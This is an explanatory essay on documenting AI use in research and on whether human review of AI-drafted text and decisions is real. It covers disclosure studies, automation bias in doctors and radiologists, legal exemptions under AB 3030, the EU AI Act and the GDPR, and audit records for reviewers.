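> An AI model chose and ran the analysis. The first author compared 60 randomly chosen cows in the model's dataset with her original notes and found no errors. A statistician, whom we thank below, re-ran the code and obtained the same results. We could not tell whether leaving out the 31 cows sold during the study affected the findings, because we have no later records of them.

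Readers can use the number of cows she checked to estimate an upper limit on the error rate, which they couldn't do from "We checked the data" alone. If a share *p* of the records is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random records is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Finding no errors in 60 records therefore makes an error rate above 5% unlikely, while finding none in 20 would make only rates above about 15% unlikely.

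The record also helps readers see what the checks missed. Re-running the code confirms that it produced the published numbers, but not that the method suits the data. A reader who knows about the 31 missing cows can decide how far to trust the result.

Some researchers consider this documentation too burdensome. Authors who have already done the checks can record them in a few sentences, especially if they made notes at the time. For those who haven't, most of the burden is the checking itself, which they arguably owed readers anyway. Requiring a record of every AI-edited sentence would be excessive, so journals could ask for one only where a result or conclusion depends on the AI's output. They also shouldn't require two reviewers, because that would penalise authors who work alone.

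Authors could still claim checks they never made. Participants in the design sessions for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* often saw disclosure as an honour system because nobody verified it. But an editor can ask the vet which 60 cows she checked and compare a few of them with her notes, while a claim that she had "reviewed" the analysis would be much harder to disprove.

### Why disclosure is not documentation

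Cwik (2026), in *Disclosure is not documentation*, argues more broadly for keeping records. In a disclosure, authors state that they used AI, usually with the tool's name and general purpose. Documentation also covers what they entered, what they did with the output, how they verified it and how they protected private information.

Cwik would match the amount of documentation to how AI was used. Language polishing would need only a brief record, while drafting, analysis and interpretation would need a fuller one. Authors could redact or privately store records that contain patient information or other confidential material. This reasonably addresses the concern about burden, but nobody has tested how long the records take or whether editors find them useful. Cwik also developed the scheme alone, without a panel of researchers and editors from different fields.

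Cwik documents the article's own AI use in enough detail to show what the checking could have missed. Elicit, an AI research tool, extracted information from 253 sources, but because of processing limits its final report covered only the 200 it had scored highest. Cwik then checked every substantive policy claim that remained in the article against the original policy or guidance. That check should catch false claims, but it can't reveal an important policy that Elicit missed or ranked below the top 200. Cwik acknowledges that the tool may have affected which sources received attention. A verification record for an AI literature search should therefore also describe any search for sources the tool left out.

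Documentation doesn't guarantee checking, and a complete log of prompts and answers could even show that nobody checked the output. For the fuller record, Cwik asks authors to describe how they verified the output, but for the brief one, only to confirm that a person reviewed it. That confirmation is enough for corrected commas but would be too little for the vet's analysis.

### Whether disclosure makes people less careful

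Someone who has disclosed AI use might feel that checking the work is now partly the readers' job. Research on conflicts of interest gives some reason to worry about this. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosing a conflict can make advice worse, because advisers may exaggerate more to make up for the distrust they expect, or may feel less guilty about misleading someone who "has been warned". The second effect is called *moral licensing*.

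Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. Some of the 147 students estimated the value of coins in six jars after seeing each jar briefly from about three feet away. Others examined the jars closely and advised the estimators, who earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimates were accurate, but others earned more when the estimates were too high, and only some of their estimators learned of this conflict.

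| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, and the estimators didn't discount them enough. After disclosure, the estimators' average answer was almost exactly right, but only because high and low answers balanced out. Individual answers were further from the truth than when the conflict was hidden.

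A second experiment in the dissertation, with 261 participants, used house prices. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,394. A later direct replication also found more biased advice after disclosure, but little or no effect on how people responded to it.

Other experiments had different results. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found deceptive advice equally common with and without disclosure. Their advisers also didn't consider deception more acceptable after disclosing, which is evidence against moral licensing. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied markets where advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

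*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses several experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. In some of them, the audience could punish bad advice or learn how accurate earlier advice had been. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. In practice, a biased adviser can usually claim to have believed the advice. Cain is defending earlier work here, but the distinction is useful for AI disclosure. Anyone can discover that a citation doesn't exist, but an author who barely looked at an AI analysis can claim to have reviewed it in good faith. A specific record of what the author checked makes that claim harder to defend if it is false.

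There are also doubts about moral licensing itself. An earlier study found that people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity, but *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports no such effect in samples of 105, 150 and 940 people. These failures don't refute the coin-jar result, because warning someone about a conflict of interest differs from writing about one's virtues. They do make moral licensing a less secure explanation for it.

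None of these experiments involved AI, and most authors who disclose AI use have no reason to exaggerate. If licensing affects them, it probably makes them check less. Rhein-Main-Universitäten's *When Transparency Changes Creativity* describes a study that comes closer to testing this, in which Jussupow, Bauer and colleagues examined how people work with AI when they know from the start that others will learn of it. But the study concerns creative collaboration, not how carefully people check facts or analyses.

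Some evidence also suggests that crediting AI can reduce effort. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands the same public-health slogans, attributed to either an AI system or a human professional. Those who thought AI had written the slogans were 13% less likely to contribute one of their own. But the participants were judging someone else's work and had nothing to disclose.

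Disclosing AI use could plausibly make people less careful, but this is unproven. Researchers could test it by giving professionals an AI draft with planted errors, then asking one group to disclose the AI's role, another to write a record of what they checked, and a third to do neither. The number of errors each group caught would be much better evidence than the coin-jar experiments.

### The moral crumple zone

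Holding human authors responsible for everything can also be unfair to them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people often take the blame for failures of automated systems they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

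At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators worsened an accident by shutting off emergency pumps. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and a substitute reading misled them into thinking there was too much water in the system. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose too far, and the plane stalled. Its angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. The crash killed all 228 people on board.

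Early news coverage of both cases focused on human error. The operators and pilots did make mistakes, and Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable when machines cannot be. She objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator and leaves out the designers, managers and regulators who shaped what the operator could see and do.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in several patients. The operators could not see the fault, and the manufacturer faced the lawsuits. Elish suggests that the operators avoided blame partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

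Another possible objection is that authors have far more control than pilots. The Air France crew had less than five minutes, while a scientist can take weeks to examine an AI analysis and can decide not to publish it. This difference supports Resnik and colleagues' position when scientists choose to use an agent and decide how closely to supervise it.

Employees often have less choice. Suppose an engineering firm requires a junior engineer to sign 40 AI-drafted inspection reports in an eight-hour day. She has 12 minutes for each, which is enough to compare the measurements with the site notes but not to examine the photographs. If the AI misses a crack shown in a photograph, a responsibility statement puts the blame on her. Yet the manager who set the quota had more control over whether anyone would catch the error. So did the software company, if it knew that its tool often missed such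 cracks.

A verification record would protect the engineer better. If each report stated that she had checked the measurements but not the photographs, the client would know what still needed checking, and the firm couldn't later claim she had examined everything. The record wouldn't excuse her for signing a report she believed was unsafe. She might risk her job by writing one, so the firm should sign its own statement about the tool it chose and the time it allowed for checking.

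## Human review of AI-assisted decisions

An engineer who signs 40 AI-drafted inspection reports a day has officially reviewed all of them, but may not have checked each one closely. In several areas of law, this kind of review can exempt an organisation from disclosing that AI wrote a text, or exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions. Laws vary greatly in how much the reviewer has to do, and some don't define it.

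### Text that needs no label after review

California's AB 3030 has been in force since 1 January 2025, according to the law firm BCLP. It covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human, according to a chart by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

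AB 3030 doesn't define "read and reviewed", so a doctor who skims a draft for five seconds could plausibly claim the exemption. According to the California Legislature (2024), the state's medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the law. But a board would need evidence of how the doctor reviewed a message, and the law doesn't require anyone to keep that evidence. Metnick, a health-care lawyer, notes concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and urges providers not to let review become a formality.

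The EU has a similar exemption for published text. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of its AI Act has required organisations to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as health or politics. They don't have to disclose this if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule doesn't cover a consultant's private advice to a client.

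The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 define human review much more fully than AB 3030 does. Someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Spellchecking, automated review and quick approval don't count. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, the exemption from labelling lapses. A publisher that wrongly omits the label risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

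Under these guidelines, a newspaper can print an AI summary of a town council's decision without a label if an editor has checked it. That is a reasonable standard, but readers can't tell whether the editor checked the summary or approved it without reading it.

### Decisions with a person in them

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. Under Article 22, an organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The organisation must also tell the person that the decision-making is automated and give meaningful information about its logic. These duties don't apply if a human makes the decision, so whether they cover an AI-assisted decision depends on how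 "solely" is interpreted.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. It concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that a person would repay a debt. A bank used that score when it decided whether to lend. On one reading, SCHUFA had only prepared the decision and the bank had made it, so the applicant had no rights against SCHUFA under Article 22.

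The court rejected that reading because it would make Article 22 easy to circumvent. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Calculating a score therefore counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

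The court gave no percentage for "strongly". Suppose a loan officer follows the score in 99 cases out of 100. She may be accepting it without checking, or the score may be so accurate that a careful officer rarely has reason to disagree. The percentage alone can't distinguish these possibilities. It would help to know what else she looked at and what happened when she disagreed.

California's privacy regulator tackles the same problem by defining what the human must do. Its regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Technology substantially replaces a person if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must:

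- know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision;
- analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

A manager who accepts every AI ranking of job applicants without opening their applications fails the second condition. A manager who reads every application but whose employer forbids departing from the ranking fails the third.

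### AI that only prepares a decision

The AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 6(3), the company that provides a system can exempt it from this category if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects departures from past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The company judges for itself whether its system qualifies, but a system that profiles people cannot be exempted.

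Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human reviewer isn't enough to take an AI system out of the high-risk category. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with that category. Whether a system is exempt depends on how close its output comes to a judgement on the individual case. Software that shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, but software that recommends refusing a particular applicant is not, even though the official makes the final decision. Sorting visa documents into folders is a procedural task unless the software also labels them "useful" or "less useful".

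The draft guidelines also cover criticism by AI, which many disclosure rules overlook. A system can qualify as improving completed work if it flags a contradiction in a finished decision, but not if it proposes a substantially different outcome.

Organisations that use these high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people will have to tell those people, even when a human makes the final decision. Under the AI Act, human review removes the duty to disclose AI use in published text, but not in high-risk decisions. The rule for high-risk decisions is easier to enforce because it depends on what the system was designed to do, not on how carefully someone reviewed its output.

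The table shows where each rule stands in December 2026.

| Rule | What the human's part affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AB 3030, California | Whether a patient message needs a disclaimer and contact instructions | In force since January 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Whether published text needs an AI label | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a decision counts as solely automated | In force since 2018 |
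| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Whether a system's task is minor enough to escape the high-risk rules | High-risk rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027 |
| California's automated-decision regulations | Whether technology substantially replaces the human | In effect since January 2026; as adopted, they give businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital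 Omnibus* reported the next day that the member states still had to negotiate the final text.

### Whether doctors catch errors in AI drafts

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every regime relies on. In its terms, a person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The two labelling exemptions rely on someone in the loop, and they make sense only if a qualified reviewer will usually catch the mistakes that matter in an AI draft.

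In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edited them as they saw fit before sending them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

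PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports on 20 doctors who reviewed AI drafts containing four errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors, or at most nine, sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. An auditor who saw their edits might have taken them as proof of a real review.

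The study was small and nobody's health was at stake. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. The errors may also have been easier to catch than in practice, because more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, and doctors might expect errors even less if faulty drafts were much rarer.

Clinicians seem to be more sceptical of AI drafts in real use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in pilots used few of the drafts offered and nearly always needed to edit those they used. But it doesn't report how many errors they missed.

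Review can also work well. In research that *For the record* cites, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, probably because clinicians know what they said and notice wrong words. A doctor who reviews an AI reply to a patient has no original to compare it with and must work out what the answer should have been. *For the record* warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, which fits the ketoacidosis case, where only five doctors caught the problem.

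### Experts who follow wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when checking it oneself would have revealed an error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. A doctor commits the first kind by passing on outdated vaccine advice from an AI draft, and the second by overlooking a blood clot because the draft didn't mention it.

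*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement among professionals, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and gave them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
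|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop in accuracy reflects both the benefit of good suggestions and the harm of bad ones, so it overstates the harm. The AI was also simulated, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust. But even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Experience helped much more than a licence did, but AB 3030 requires only that a reviewer have a licence or certificate.

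*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved without AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists, and that biased suggestions markedly reduced the gains. This is a problem for any workplace that relies on human review, because the people who benefit most from AI may be the least able to notice when it is wrong.

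The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. They weren't reviewing professional decisions, but a caseworker who can accept a draft with one click and must fill in a form to reject it has the same incentive to accept it.

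### What improves review

Evidence is mixed on whether having the AI explain its output reduces over-reliance. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make checking the output easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, if a draft links "your potassium was normal" to the dated test result, the doctor can check the claim in seconds. A fluent paragraph on why potassium matters gives her more to read without helping her check the claim.

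*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. This is simple for a mammogram rating or a loan decision but harder for a letter, since a doctor who had to write her own reply first would save no time. She could instead read the patient's message and note the main point, such as "possible clot, needs to be seen today", before opening the AI's draft. If the draft doesn't mention a clot, the omission is much easier to see.

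Early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which suggests helping users form accurate expectations of its performance. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately gave participants inaccurate expectations by making the first ten suggestions correct. An employer could start new reviewers on a set of drafts that includes typical mistakes, then show them which mistakes they missed, though nobody has shown how long the benefit would last.

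Adding a second AI model as reviewer wouldn't satisfy the Article 50(4) exemption. In one example, the European Commission concludes that articles still need a label when one AI system writes them, another reviews and edits them, and a human checks only the grammar.

### One thousand decisions

Suppose a benefits office has AI draft 1,000 decisions, and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors does slightly better than the average doctor in the simulation. She corrects 20 of the wrong decisions and signs the other 30.

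| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Wrong decisions signed | Share of drafts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything unread | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Catches 40% of errors | 20 | 30 | 2% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 45 | 5 | 4.5% |

Her review is worth having because it removes 20 errors, but she could also introduce some. If she wrongly changed just 2% of the 950 correct drafts, she would add 19 errors. That would leave 49 wrong decisions, almost as many as if she had signed every draft unread.

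If reviewed output is exempt from disclosure, none of the 30 people who get a wrong decision will learn that AI drafted it. Suppose the model consistently misreads the income of people with two part-time jobs. Each complaint would look like an isolated mistake by a tired official, and the office might retrain the official while the model kept making the same mistake. A label on all 1,000 decisions would give a lawyer or ombudsman with several similar complaints a reason to ask about the software, although it wouldn't show which decisions were wrong.

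### Records that show whether review is real

A record of AI-assisted decisions, like the verification records that authors can publish, should show what the reviewer did, because an overseer such as a regulator or an internal auditor can't judge the review from the signature. Each of the most useful items in the record still leaves out something about the review.

| Record | What it can reveal | Why it isn't enough alone |
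|---|---|---|
| The AI's original proposal | What the reviewer started from, and errors that recur across cases | It shows nothing about the review |
| The human's changes, with reasons | Whether changes affected the outcome or only the wording | Doctors in the simulation edited drafts and left serious errors in |
| Time spent | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the case | A reviewer can leave a file open while making tea |
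| Override rate, the share of proposals the reviewer rejects or substantially changes | Reviewers who never disagree | A low rate may mean that the AI is accurate |
| Authority to refuse, and what happened after refusals | Whether disagreement was a realistic option | A reviewer with full authority may never use it |

Review time is most useful for detecting the worst cases. A 400-word letter takes 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If a doctor approves hundreds of such letters in 15 seconds each, she hasn't read them all, and AB 3030's exemption shouldn't apply.

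An override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer catches the AI's errors. The benefits reviewer changes 2% of drafts and misses most of the errors. Another reviewer could also change 2% because only that many drafts contained mistakes and she caught them all. To tell the two apart, the overseer needs to know how many errors remain in the decisions each reviewer left unchanged.

An overseer can estimate how many errors a reviewer catches by having someone else decide a random sample of the unchanged cases again without seeing the AI's draft. The benefits reviewer left 980 drafts unchanged, of which 30 are wrong, so a sample of 200 should contain about six errors. If it contains six, the overseer would estimate that about 29 errors remain and that the reviewer catches 20 out of 49, or 41%. This estimate is rough, because the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to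 60%, and it assumes that the second person decides correctly. It is still far better evidence of real review than a signature or a 2% override rate.

A job description alone doesn't show that officials can reject a draft in practice. If an office requires three levels of approval for each rejection, few officials will reject anything. The record should therefore include how long rejections take, how often managers reverse them, and how many cases each official has to clear in a day. Such a record would also help protect the engineer with 40 reports from being blamed for failures they had little control over.

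### Cost, privacy and surveillance

Real review may use up the time that AI was supposed to save. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). In the simulations that *For the record* reviews, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

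This objection is a good reason to avoid AI drafts where they save no time, but a weak reason to avoid keeping records. Software can log the proposal, the changes and the time without any extra work by the reviewer. Most of the work is in deciding a sample of cases again, which would take about 33 hours for 200 cases at ten minutes each. An office could sample more heavily where a mistake would harm someone's income or health, and very little where it would be minor, such as misstated opening hours.

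The records also contain sensitive information. The AI's proposal may include a diagnosis, or an accusation of fraud that the official rightly deleted. If the accusation stayed in the file, a later reader might mistake it for a finding. The office should store rejected proposals separately, limit who can open them, and delete them once the time for appeals and audits has passed. A regulator can often work from totals and a small sample of cases.

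Surveillance of staff is the hardest of these problems, because the data that show when reviewers approve AI output without checking it also let a manager time every employee to the second. Review times and override rates become less reliable measures of careful review once reviewers know that a manager judges them on those figures. Someone who needs a 5% override rate can change "shall" to "will" in one letter out of 20. A manager could also use the data to punish slow, careful reviewers, which would produce the rubber-stamping the data were meant to prevent.

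Reporting review times and override rates by team would avoid much of this harm, as would barring their use in pay and promotion. An auditor would look at an individual's record only after a sample or a complaint had revealed a problem. One careless reviewer can go unnoticed in a careful team, but this arrangement still seems better because quotas and awkward software affect everyone on the team, and an overseer can change those more easily than one person's attention span.

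### What to tell the person affected

Whether people want AI use disclosed seems to depend on more than whether someone checked the result. Readers in Fang, Wen and Lee's experiment were more likely to want disclosure when the writer had barely edited the AI's text, though patients and benefit applicants may feel differently. Yet under AB 3030, a doctor who approves an AI draft needn't disclose it, even if she changes nothing.

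Disclosing AI use tends to lower other people's trust in the person who discloses it, so a label might also lead some patients to ignore good advice. Suppose the 1,000 decisions were medical messages, with 30 wrong ones left after review. If a label led half of the 30 patients with wrong advice to question it, it would help 15 people. If it also led more than about 1.5% of the other 970 to disregard correct advice, they would outnumber the 15. The comparison also depends on how serious the consequences are, since a missed blood clot matters more than an unnecessary phone call.

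A bare warning gives patients a reason to doubt the message but no way to resolve the doubt. The instructions for reaching a human are more useful, and AB 3030's exemption removes those as well. In the ketoacidosis case, the parent needed to know which symptoms meant that the child should be seen at once. A reviewed message could keep both parts in a couple of sentences:

> AI drafted this reply, and Dr Osei checked it against your child's record. If your child is breathing fast, is very sleepy or keeps vomiting, get emergency care now. Call the clinic about anything else that doesn't fit this advice.

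The clinic should send this only if Dr Osei did check the record. Someone refused a loan, by contrast, needs to know which facts counted against them, whether the loan officer could depart from the score, and how to get another person to look at the application. The statement "A member of our team reviewed your application" includes none of this information.
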